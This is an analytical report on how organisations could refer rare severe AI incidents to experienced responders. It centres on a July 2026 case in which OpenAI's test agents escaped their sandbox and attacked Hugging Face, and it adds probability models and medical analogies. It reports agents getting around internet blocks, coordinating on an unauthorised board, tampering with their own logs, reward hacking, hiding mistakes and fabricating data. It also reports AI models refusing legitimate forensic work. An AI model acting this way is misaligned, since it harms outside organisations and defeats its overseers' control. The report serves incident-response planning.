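# Routing rare AI incidents to responders who have seen them before

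## What counts as a rare severe AI incident and who responds to it

Organisations that build or use advanced AI systems sometimes face a severe incident, in which a system attacks someone else's computers, helps a criminal do serious damage, or escapes the limits its operators set. These incidents are so rare that the people who must respond have usually never handled one, though someone at another company or institute may have. A *referral* means passing the incident, or a request for help with it, to those more experienced people. Medicine, aviation and cybersecurity have long-established ways to do this. AI developers are only beginning to build theirs, and two companies had to improvise in July 2026.

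### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is an AI model with tools that let it carry out long tasks with little supervision.) OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to see the models' full ability.

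According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, the agents reached the public internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board and that some 700 of them joined the attack.

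Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its automated monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged it, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026). Staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced stolen credentials, and called in outside forensic specialists and law enforcement. They ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, but they still did not know whose model was behind it.

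Hugging Face's staff also faced a problem that no ordinary response plan would have covered. They turned to commercial AI models to help read the attack log, which held more than 17,000 events. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

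When OpenAI learned of the break-in, it did not know that its own agents were responsible. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged odd behaviour on OpenAI's own network, and responders began to stop the test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that an OpenAI hostname had turned up in its own investigation. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first drew data from Hugging Face's production systems, and a week since the attack ended. OpenAI went public on July 21. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI approached it about the attack, according to Reuters' reporting in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't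 realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

OpenAI then brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the intrusion, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. By then the immediate danger to Hugging Face had passed. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun containment before the two teams connected.

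### Control incidents, near-misses and cybersecurity incidents

To Hugging Face this was a cybersecurity incident, a category with a settled definition in US law. To OpenAI it was also a *control incident*, a term that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined only in October 2026. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents, without instruction, take significant actions that breach the explicit or implicit limits their operator set to define the task or preserve human oversight. The breach may happen during development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

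"Without instruction" here means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so those actions are not the primary cause of a control incident. A *near-miss* is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

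The agencies class an event as a control incident when an AI system is its *source*, and as a cybersecurity incident when a computer system or the information in it is the *target*. One event can be both, as in July. But an agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery without permission causes a control incident without any hacking, and the theft of a model's files is a cybersecurity incident even if no agent misbehaved. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) also listed AI as a victim or target, and as a deceiver that may serve either an attacker (better phishing) or a defender (a decoy system).

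The classification affects what sort of expert to call, but the responder may be unable to make it. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent was attacking it, but not whether a criminal had sent the agent or a developer had lost control of it, because that information was in OpenAI's records. Severity can also be unclear. Under the October definition, the July incident arguably began in May, when agents in training first got around the block on their internet access. Whether that breach was "significant" is a judgement call, and the agencies list a system of severity scores as future work.

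### Sharing, reporting and responding

In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. *Information sharing* is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge between organisations, without a particular event to trigger it. *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to an authority that a qualifying incident has happened. It usually goes one way, and a law or agreement usually requires it. *Incident response* is the work of containing, limiting and recovering from an incident once someone has identified it.

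A referral needs something from each of them. People must know beforehand who has handled which incidents, the new incident must be reported, and someone must then come in time to help. A system can do well at one of these and fail at the others. The Forum itself warns that requiring companies to report incidents does not create the capacity to respond to them. A reporting law can alert an official to an incident without getting the company help from anyone who has seen one before.

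The industry's existing scheme is a March 2025 agreement under which the Forum's member firms (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information to improve their response plans before an incident, among other things. The agreement does not cover lending people in an emergency. Hugging Face was not one of the six firms. In July, a public blog post and matching credentials connected the two investigations.

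### What each party can see and switch off

The Forum expects the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams to lead a response and outsiders to support them. That makes sense for an incident inside one company, but when an agent enters someone else's systems, no single party has both the evidence and control of the systems involved.

| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off |
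|---|---|---|
| Developer, which builds the model | Training records, internal logs and the model's written reasoning | The test, the training run and the model itself |
| Deployer, which puts the model to work | The agent's instructions and its actions on the deployer's systems | The agent's tasks, accounts and permissions there |
| Outside evaluator | The transcripts, data and staff that the developer makes available | Nothing, unless the developer grants the power |
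| Affected third party | Traces of the agent on its own machines | Its own servers and credentials |
| Regulator or other authority | What companies report or the law lets it demand | Whatever its legal powers cover |

OpenAI was both developer and deployer in July, which simplified matters. If a customer had been running the agents, the customer would have had the instructions, OpenAI would have controlled the model, and Hugging Face would have suffered the damage. Even so, OpenAI could have stopped the attack at its source but did not know it was under way, while Hugging Face knew but could only defend its own machines. METR and Redwood later worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts that OpenAI supplied, most of them covering July 7 to July 13. An experienced responder therefore needs access as well as skill, and whichever party in the table controls that access has to grant it.

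### The stages of a response

Security teams follow a standard sequence: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued in a talk abstract for a NIST (2026) workshop that every phase needs rethinking when attackers target a model or an autonomous agent.

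The October guidance builds on that sequence and sorts ten voluntary practices into five stages. A developer prepares by designing technical controls and getting its organisation and staff ready. It detects incidents by monitoring for unexpected activity and by testing and protecting the monitors. It responds by collecting and analysing evidence and shutting down the unwanted activity. It recovers by verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. It reports by coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly.

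Prior experience could matter wherever these stages call for judgement, starting with recognising that something serious is happening. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and others reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counted these among several signals the company failed to act on. The agents then overloaded an internal software service, and on July 5 responders found that they had gained administrator-level control of it. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or what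 the agents' communication signified. OpenAI thus already employed people who had seen the behaviour, but referral within the company failed and their knowledge did not reach the people making the decision.

Evidence can be lost quickly during an incident. OpenAI preserved the storage of the compromised service on July 5, but rebuilding the service also wiped the message board from the live system. METR and Redwood told Forlini that during the attack itself, agents put considerable effort into altering the logs of their own actions. A responder who had seen this before would presumably copy the records to a place the agents could not reach before doing much else. Hugging Face concluded from the refusals it met that responders should choose and vet a capable model in advance and run it on their own infrastructure. A second victim could learn this from the first with almost no effort.

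Containment leaves the least time to find help. On July 19 the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An outside expert would have had to join within an hour or two to help limit that access. Other parts of containment took much longer. By July 23 staff had reported that every workload using the family of research models was shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found and stopped another saved version of the model. A security specialist knows to look for footholds an intruder has left behind, but it takes a different background to ask how many copies of the model the company is still running.

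Finding the cause takes both security and alignment expertise. Investigators have to identify the software flaws that let the agents out, which is familiar work for a firm like CrowdStrike, and also work out why the agents looked for a way out. OpenAI found that some models had earned rewards in training for getting around their environment, and it concluded that recognising and handling such behaviour can take alignment, safety, security and training specialists together. METR's investigators and a Redwood colleague spent six days in total at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR thinks a full inquiry into an agent's motives could take weeks or months (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Critics ask why the developers rely on small research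 groups instead of established incident response firms (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The question is fair, but in July neither a research group nor an incident response firm could have done the whole job.

Then someone must decide when to restart. After discovering the administrator-level compromise on July 5, OpenAI blocked the routes it had found, rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Early on July 8 (UTC), agents were back on the public internet. The repairs had closed particular holes but left in place agents that were good at finding new ones. OpenAI has since begun to define which behaviours require escalation and who may pause, isolate or restore a system. Johnson notes that the federal guidance would have senior executives take part in decisions to pause or restart. An executive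 facing this decision for the first time would still need advice from somebody who had faced it before.

### Why experience is scarce

Agents that exceed their limits are not rare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, The Decoder reports. Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed during the summer that their models had escaped tests and hacked real organisations or websites, and company researchers told of possibly hundreds or thousands of similar escapes, by Johnson's account. If those guesses are roughly right, there are many minor and unnoticed incidents. Severe incidents that people recognised at the time and worked through to the end are scarce, and only those give anyone practice in responding.

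*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development as concentrated in a small number of private laboratories, so few response teams could have learned from a frontier incident. Those teams also tend not to share what they learn. Developers guard details of their models and infrastructure for commercial and security reasons, and disclosure carries legal risk. Axios reported that by late August the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI over the July incident, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that firms share less when they fear penalties, liability or lost advantage.

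Experience may also go out of date. The model that drove the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since locked away. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, went on sale that month, and by August OpenAI was preparing its next model, Astra. People who worked on the July response know a great deal about how one generation of agents behaved in one company's test environment. Some of that knowledge, such as the need to account for every running copy of a model, will apply to the next incident, but some probably won't.

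Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and research about AI security priorities. The experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, and response frameworks and playbooks third in cost-effectiveness. The authors disclose that several of them work for companies that sell AI security services, but these two priorities are not among those they identify as most closely matching their products. A playbook can record only what somebody has already learned, and responders cannot ask it questions during an incident.

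Three arrangements could bring in responders who have handled earlier incidents. A shared response team serves a defined group of organisations and gains experience from all their incidents. Under a mutual aid agreement, organisations promise in advance to lend one another staff or equipment in an emergency. A specialist body investigates one severe incident after another, whichever company is affected.

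## The arithmetic of pooling experience of rare events

All three arrangements let one organisation draw on incidents that happened to others. The pooling model below uses basic probability to show how much that can help. All its inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often a particular kind of severe AI incident occurs.

### The chance that somebody has seen it before

Suppose one kind of incident occurs at a firm at random times, r times a year on average, and no occurrence makes the next more or less likely (a Poisson process). The chance that the firm has no such incident in T years is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718, so the chance that it has at least one is 1 − e^(−rT). If n such firms pool their experience, the group encounters incidents n times as often, and the chance that at least one member has seen one is 1 − e^(−nrT).

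With r = 0.05, each firm sees the incident about once in 20 years. Over three years, a single firm has about a 14% chance of having seen it, and a pool of ten has about a 78% chance. A referral is useful only when the affected firm has not seen the incident before and another member has. The chance of that is the difference between the two figures, about 64%.

| How often the incident strikes each firm | Firm has met it within 3 years | Pool of ten has met it | Only another member has met it |
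|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 200 years | 1.5% | 14% | 12% |
| Once in 20 years | 14% | 78% | 64% |
| Once in 2 years | 78% | Nearly 100% | 22% |

Pooling helps most with moderately rare incidents. For ten firms over three years, the chance that at least one has seen a given incident exceeds the chance that any particular firm has by at most about 70 percentage points. The gap is that large when each firm would meet the incident about once in 12 years. Usually nobody in the pool has seen a much rarer incident, and most firms have already learned to handle much more common ones themselves.

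Real firms would face different incident rates. The pool's chance depends only on the group's total, so it would still be 78% if one large developer had 0.32 of the group's 0.5 incidents a year and nine smaller firms had 0.02 each. Joining would raise the large developer's chance only from 62% to 78%, but each small firm's from 6% to 78%. A pool may therefore struggle to recruit the members it needs most, because large developers would gain least from joining even though they have the most experience to share.

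### How forgetting shrinks the pool

The three-year window only roughly approximates memory, because people leave and those who stay forget. Let E be the number of cases that a firm's staff still remember. New cases add r a year and forgetting and departures remove dE, so E settles at r/d, where the two rates balance. With d = 0.25, half of any experience is lost in about 2.8 years. Staff at a single firm then remember 0.2 cases on average, and those in a pool of ten firms remember 2. At any given moment, the chance that at least one case is remembered is about 18% for the single firm and 86% for the pool.

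A new pool would take time to reach that level. If it started with no cases, it would hold only about one after three years.

The result depends heavily on d, and published estimates vary widely. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found virtually no loss at an engineering firm, while *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* cites a loss of 3–6% a month at shipyards. Losses at that rate would cut the pool's two cases to between 0.7 and 1.4.

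### When a referral saves time

A standard learning curve assumes that each doubling of the number of cases cuts the time a case takes by a fixed share. If that share is 20%, the second case takes 80% as long as the first, the third about 70%, the fourth 64% and the eighth about 51%. Most of the benefit comes early, and going from the seventh case to the eighth saves only about 2% of the time the first case took. This is encouraging for rare incidents, because a helper who has handled just one or two cases would already take 20% to 30% less time than a beginner.

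But only the people who did the work move along the curve, so two pools with the same total experience can differ greatly in how much they help. If eight incidents struck eight different firms, the pool has eight teams with one case each, and whichever team takes the ninth incident will need 80% of the time its first case took. A single shared team that had worked on all eight would need about 49%.

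A referral also takes time to arrange. Let H be the time the affected firm would need on its own, s the share of that time an experienced outsider saves, and c the time it takes to find the outsider, clear them to see confidential material and brief them. The incident takes H without a referral and c + (1 − s)H with one, so a referral saves time only if c is less than sH.

For an incident that would last four weeks, an outsider on their third case saves about 8.4 days, so a firm could spend a week on contracts and security checks and still save time. Urgent containment leaves much less time for this. On July 19, about five and a half hours passed between the alert at OpenAI and the start of the shutdown. The same 30 percent saving would be about 1 hour 40 minutes, which is hardly enough to find the right person, let alone clear and brief them. For this stage, the firm would have to do nearly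 all the finding and clearing before the incident.

The rule is strictest when the firm stops work while it waits. If half the team keeps working and the outsider can build on their work, c can be as high as 46% of H, rather than 30%. A pool can therefore help just by having its own coordinator find the expert, so that the affected firm's responders can keep working.

The outsider may also be the wrong person. If the match is right with probability q and a wrong match saves nothing, c must be less than qsH. Large cloud companies have records of how often they send incidents to the wrong internal team. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that Microsoft's teams had to reassign 14.3% of the generative AI incidents detected by people rather than automated monitors. *DeepTriage* (2020) put the figure for customer-reported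 cloud incidents at nearly a third. If a third of referrals went wrong, the 8.4 days would shrink to 5.6. Matches between companies would probably go wrong more often, since no common ticket system lists who handles what. A wrong match can also prolong an incident. *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024) cites evidence that sending an incident to the wrong team can delay a fix as much as tenfold.

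Guidance that is already written avoids most of the work of finding, clearing and briefing an expert. Chen and colleagues found that engineers took less time to resolve incidents that came with a troubleshooting guide. In a four-week incident, a guide that shortens the work by 10% saves 2.8 days. An expert who shortens it by 30% saves 8.4 days, but the week needed to bring them in reduces that to 1.4.

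### Incidents that nobody has seen

Referral can't help with an incident that no responder has seen before. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate how often something new will turn up. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the problem with an urn of coloured balls. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next ball will have a new colour is the number of colours drawn exactly once so far, divided by the number of draws.

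The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is the number of kinds recorded only once divided by the total number of records. If a pool has 60 records and 18 kinds appear only once, that chance is about 30%. This is because any one of the 60 records, had it arrived last, would have been new to the pool only if no other record was of the same kind, which is true of 18 of them. The next incident is in much the same position as a record that arrived last.

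Even if everyone remembered everything and came at once, any referral scheme could therefore match only about 70% of incidents to an earlier case in the pool. This estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) put its worst-case average squared error at about 0.61 divided by the number of records. For 60 records, that means a typical error of up to about 10 percentage points.

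How people sort the records can matter even more. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six further incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September. In one, an AI model summarized its own work and included instructions in the summaries to ignore developer messages. In another, models concealed mistakes during training, and in a third, models searched for leaked credentials and then made up data. Two more involved uploading files to public websites, and in the last, models used an internal software repository as a message board.

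If each of the six incidents counts as its own kind, the Good–Turing estimate is 100%. Grouping the two uploads lowers it to 67%. Sorting all six into two kinds, deception and unauthorised channels, with three in each, lowers it to zero. OpenAI treated 27 altered summaries as one incident. If each summary counts as a separate incident of the same kind, and the other five incidents stay distinct, the estimate is 5 out of 32, or 16%. Six incidents are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same choices would affect an estimate from a larger set.

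The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, treats an event as a "variant" of an earlier incident if the two share similar causes, harms and system characteristics, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). A pool could count an incident with no variants as a kind recorded once, but its members would still have to agree on what "similar" means. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an unsolved question.

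### Several incidents at once

A pool also needs enough people to handle incidents that overlap. Suppose each of the ten firms has 0.5 severe incidents a year of all kinds (ten kinds at 0.05 each, say), and each incident lasts four weeks on average. The average number under way at any moment is then 10 × 0.5 × 4/52, or about 0.385. If incidents arrive independently, 68% of the time there are none under way, and 26% of the time there is exactly one. There are two or more about 5.7% of the time, or 21 days a year, and three or more about 0.7% of the time, or less than three days a year.

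These figures understate the chance of a clash for a firm asking for help. When a new incident begins, the chance that at least one other is already running is about 32%. With about five incidents a year across the group, a single response team would already be busy for one or two of them. On these assumptions, two teams would be enough for about 94% of the ten firms' requests, and three would be enough for more than 99%.

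### One cause, many victims

The arithmetic no longer holds if one fault hits many firms at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that it can defeat the purpose of having backups. Bäckström, He and colleagues write in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* that it violates the assumption in nuclear risk models that failures are independent, because the probability of one failure then depends on whether others have occurred.

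Suppose a tenth of each firm's severe incidents now come from faults that strike all ten firms at once. Each firm still averages 0.5 incidents a year, so the average workload is unchanged, but once in 20 years all ten need help together. If that emergency lasts four weeks, the chance that one is under way at any given moment is about 1 in 260. When incidents were independent, the chance of ten running at once was roughly 1 in 70 billion. A third team makes no practical difference in such an emergency, and the other members have no staff to lend.

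AI firms have reason to take this case seriously. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold 80% of the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on. A flaw at one of these firms could quickly reach every application that uses its models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns of single points of failure, and adds that separately developed models may share weaknesses.

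Buying from several suppliers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are large or come from the same company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two strong models from different companies erred together more than two weak models from one company. The two papers differ on how much the supplier matters, but both link greater size or capability to more shared errors. Neither tested whether the models would cause security or control incidents together.

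The incidents of summer 2026 were not clearly independent either. Anthropic's test escapes came to light within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and the UK's AI Security Institute then reported unsanctioned actions by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the research organisation the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), identifies three conditions common to all these cases: disabled safety classifiers, no real-time monitoring and some route to the internet. IST asks whether the leading labs have crossed a shared capability threshold. If they have, incident rates could rise everywhere at once without any single flaw causing the rise.

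Researchers who model cyberattacks have already given up the simple Poisson process for this reason. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, used a process in which each attack and each newly published software flaw temporarily raise the rate of further attacks. When they refined the list of published flaws, the estimated share of attacks triggered by earlier ones fell by nearly half. Much of what looked like contagion may therefore have come from shared weaknesses. Boumezoued et al. warn that this kind of accumulation of attacks undermines the pooling on which insurance depends.

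One advantage of a common cause is that the same remedy may work for everyone. If a flaw strikes ten firms over several days, the first victim may have no staff to spare, but it can tell the other nine what to look for and what to switch off. A pool that passes on such instructions could still do a lot of good in an emergency where only lending people would fail.

### Changing rates and changing kinds

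The pooling model also assumes a constant rate, which looks doubtful for AI. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for evidence of AI systems acting covertly or against their users' wishes. They found 65 incidents in the month from October 12, 2025 and 319 in the month to March 12, 2026, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that an AI filter flagged as possible evidence rose only 1.7-fold, so wider discussion alone does not explain the increase, although better reporting might. At Microsoft, Chen and colleagues found that generative AI incidents rose nearly tenfold after GPT-4 appeared.

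If severe incidents also grew 4.9-fold, the pool of ten would have two or more under way at once 56% of the time instead of 5.7%. But severe incidents may not grow at the same pace as minor ones, and nobody yet has a reliable count of either. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, most of which had caused no known real-world harm. Some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off.

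r therefore depends heavily on the severity threshold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored incidents out of nine, on a scale that mixes seriousness with strength of evidence. They found 698 incidents scoring at least five, 30 scoring at least seven and only one scoring eight. Raising the threshold from five to seven cuts the count by a factor of 23. Public databases cannot establish the value of r, because they define incidents differently and, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out, AI-related harms are systematically underreported.

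The most important assumption is that incidents fall into stable kinds. A case from last year helps only if this year's incident resembles it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found behaviour that earlier research had not described, including possible attempts by a model to hide its reasoning from a second model that summarises it for users. Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the technology of the years before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". With nearly everything in one category, the Good–Turing estimate would fall towards zero even if new kinds of incident kept appearing.

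In the pooling model, this acts as a second form of forgetting. If cases lose their relevance at a rate of m a year as AI models change, the pool's stock of useful cases is nr/(d + m). With m = 1, a case stays relevant for about a year on average. The pool's stock then falls from 2 to 0.4, and its chance of having at least one useful case falls from 86% to 33%. The chance for a firm on its own falls from 18% to 4%. Pooling still makes a firm about eight times as likely to find a useful case, but the pool has none about two-thirds of the time.

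Broader lessons, such as the need to account for every running copy of a model, stay useful longer than knowledge of specific incidents. Suppose specific knowledge saves 20% of the response time, general knowledge saves 10%, and the pool almost always has some general knowledge. If AI models changed slowly, the pool would have the relevant specific knowledge 86% of the time, so that knowledge would save 17% on average. If a case stays relevant for only a year, the average falls to about 7%, which is less than general lessons save.

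## Whether experience of similar cases improves the response, and how long it lasts

The pooling model was based on the assumption that someone who has handled a similar incident will handle the next one faster. Medicine has plenty of data on whether this is true, because hospitals record how many operations they perform and how many patients die.

### Hospitals that see more cases

*Regionalization of Health Care in Head and Neck Cancer* describes a 2002 study by Birkmeyer and colleagues of 2.5 million patients who had one of 14 kinds of cardiovascular or cancer surgery. Patients were less likely to die in hospitals that operated on more people, but the size of the difference varied widely between operations.

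The difference can be very large in hard cases. *Hospital Surgical Volume and Regional Disparities in Congenital Heart Surgery Outcomes* used Korean insurance claims from 2002 to 2021 for surgery on heart defects present from birth. In the riskiest group of operations, 23.17% of patients died within 30 days at hospitals with 20 or fewer cases a year, compared with 3.57% at hospitals with more than 40. Across all risk groups, after adjustment, the odds of death were about 3.7 times as high at hospitals with below-average volume.

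Figures like these don't prove that practice saves lives. *What underlies the observed hospital volume-outcome relationship?* sets out two explanations. Hospitals may improve through practice, or already good hospitals may attract more patients, which researchers call selective referral. Small hospitals may also treat a different mix of patients. If selective referral explains the gap, patients would still be better off choosing the busy hospital, but sending more cases to an ordinary team would not make it good. A new AI response team would then need good people from the start.

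To separate the explanations, researchers look for something that affects which hospital a patient goes to but not how sick the patient is. *Optimal surgeon and hospital volume thresholds to reduce mortality*, a study of heart bypass surgery, used the distance to the nearest hospital and to the nearest high-volume hospital. Patients at low-volume hospitals had 4.09 times the odds of dying, which suggests that volume itself matters. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.33 to 12.55, so the effect could be modest or very large. The method also fails if people who live far from a high-volume hospital are less healthy for other reasons. Patients of low-volume surgeons had 1.69 times the odds of dying, with a much narrower interval (1.21 to 2.38). However, distance predicts a patient's hospital better than it predicts their surgeon.

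Following the same hospitals over time gives weaker evidence that experience helps. *Influence of trends in hospital volume over time on patient outcomes* covered 759,928 patients who had one of ten operations at 694 French hospitals between 2010 and 2014. Deaths did not clearly fall where volume rose. For colectomy, the removal of part or all of the large bowel, the risk of death was 1.04 times as high at hospitals with rising volume as at those with steady volume, and 1.08 times as high at those with falling volume. Neither difference was statistically significant.

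But five years is short, and a hospital that already does a hundred colectomies a year is far along its learning curve. The French results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of going from no cases to one or two, which matters most for rare AI incidents.

Severe acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, comes closer to that step, because some hospitals see only about one severe case a year. *The effect of hospital volume on patient outcomes in severe acute pancreatitis* found that patients at higher-volume hospitals had a nearly 40% lower risk of dying than those at the hospitals with the fewest cases. The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences in treatment, so experienced hospitals apparently did better because they treated patients differently. Other hospitals could copy some of that treatment from a written guide, but not the parts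 that depend on specialist staff or equipment.

Several countries now concentrate high-risk surgery in fewer hospitals. According to *In-hospital mortality and failure to rescue following hepatobiliary surgery in Germany*, this contributed to a fall in deaths from operations to remove the oesophagus or pancreas in the United States and the Netherlands. How much it contributed is unclear, since other parts of care may have improved over the same years. For liver and bile duct surgery, US studies found fewer deaths at busier hospitals, but a British study found no significant difference.

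Additional studies have not settled how many cases a hospital needs. *Hospital volume-mortality association after esophagectomy for cancer* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2024) pools 56 studies of a single operation, with 385,469 patients, yet begins by describing the relationship between volume and mortality as unclear. *Hospital and surgeon volume versus outcomes after colorectal cancer surgery* (Ho, Rama and colleagues, 2026) calls volume a poor proxy for quality and notes that minimum thresholds are unclear. Anyone choosing an AI response team by its number of past incidents would face the same difficulty, with far fewer cases to study.

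### Skill that does not travel

When a country centralises surgery, patients travel to an experienced team and its equipment, but an expert responding to an AI incident usually has to work on the affected company's systems with that company's staff. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, tested whether skill carries over between workplaces by studying heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations they had recently done there, but not significantly with the number they had done elsewhere.

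The comparison is between the same surgeon's work in different places, so talent alone cannot explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that surgeons depend on nurses, anaesthetists, equipment and routines they know. But surgeons and hospitals do not assign cases at random, so some of the difference may arise because a surgeon treats different kinds of patients in each place.

*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a new surgical technique was introduced. Experience of the same procedure improved a surgeon's performance more than experience of related procedures did, but the benefit was also more specific to one hospital. If incident response works the same way, the person who has handled the most similar incident has the most useful knowledge, but much of it may depend on their own company's logs,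 tools and colleagues. An outsider would then save less time than their record suggests, unless someone who knows the affected systems works with them.

### The malignant hyperthermia hotline

Another option is for the expert to advise remotely. Anaesthetists can get such help with malignant hyperthermia, a reaction to certain anaesthetic gases and muscle relaxants in genetically susceptible people. The patient's muscles burn energy uncontrollably, and the patient can overheat and die. The Malignant Hyperthermia Association of the United States runs a 24-hour hotline that connects anaesthetists to a specialist during such a crisis.

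Hardly any anaesthetists learn to treat malignant hyperthermia from their own cases. *Malignant hyperthermia in Poland* (Cieniewicz and Trzebicki, 2023) surveyed 238 anaesthesia departments, which reported ten episodes between 2014 and 2019, or about one per department every 140 years. A specialist who took calls from all 238 departments would hear of a new case about every seven months.

A hotline also makes referral very quick. The caller already has the number, needs no contract and can describe the patient in the profession's shared vocabulary. In the pooling model, c, the time a referral takes, is a few minutes, so even a small saving of time justifies the call.

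Petersen, Kaisers and Rueffert (2014), in *100 telephone conversations about malignant hyperthermia*, analysed calls to a university hospital department in Leipzig over about three years. This was a general enquiry service rather than the American hotline. Patients made 76 of the 100 calls and doctors made 24, only nine of which were about an accident under anaesthesia. Most callers wanted general information or were asking about a family history. An AI advice line might likewise spend most of its time on questions from worried people with no incident under way. Answering them would still be useful if it helped those people prepare.

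Call records cannot show whether the hotline's advice saved anyone, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same patient without it. The hotline could look ineffective if doctors call only about the worst cases, or better than it is if the best-prepared hospitals are the ones that call. A trial that refused advice to half the callers would be unethical.

The long fall in deaths from malignant hyperthermia also doesn't settle whether experience improves the response. *Research hotspots and trends in malignant hyperthermia due to anesthesia* reports that mortality dropped from 80% to under 10%, and credits the drug dantrolene and routine monitoring of patients' exhaled carbon dioxide. *Malignant hyperthermia when dantrolene is not readily available* collected 92 published cases from China, of which 45.7% were fatal. Mortality there fell to 36% in 2011–2020 even without the drug.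 Better recognition or supportive care could explain that fall, but so could a change in which cases doctors chose to publish.

Some patients whose doctors suspect malignant hyperthermia also turn out not to have it, and their recoveries would make a hotline look more effective than it is. Specialists normally need a muscle biopsy or genetic test to be sure. In Hellblom, Soller and Samuelsson's *Malignant Hyperthermia in Sweden* (2026), the first person investigated had both a history of a reaction and a confirmed diagnosis in only 288 of 544 families.

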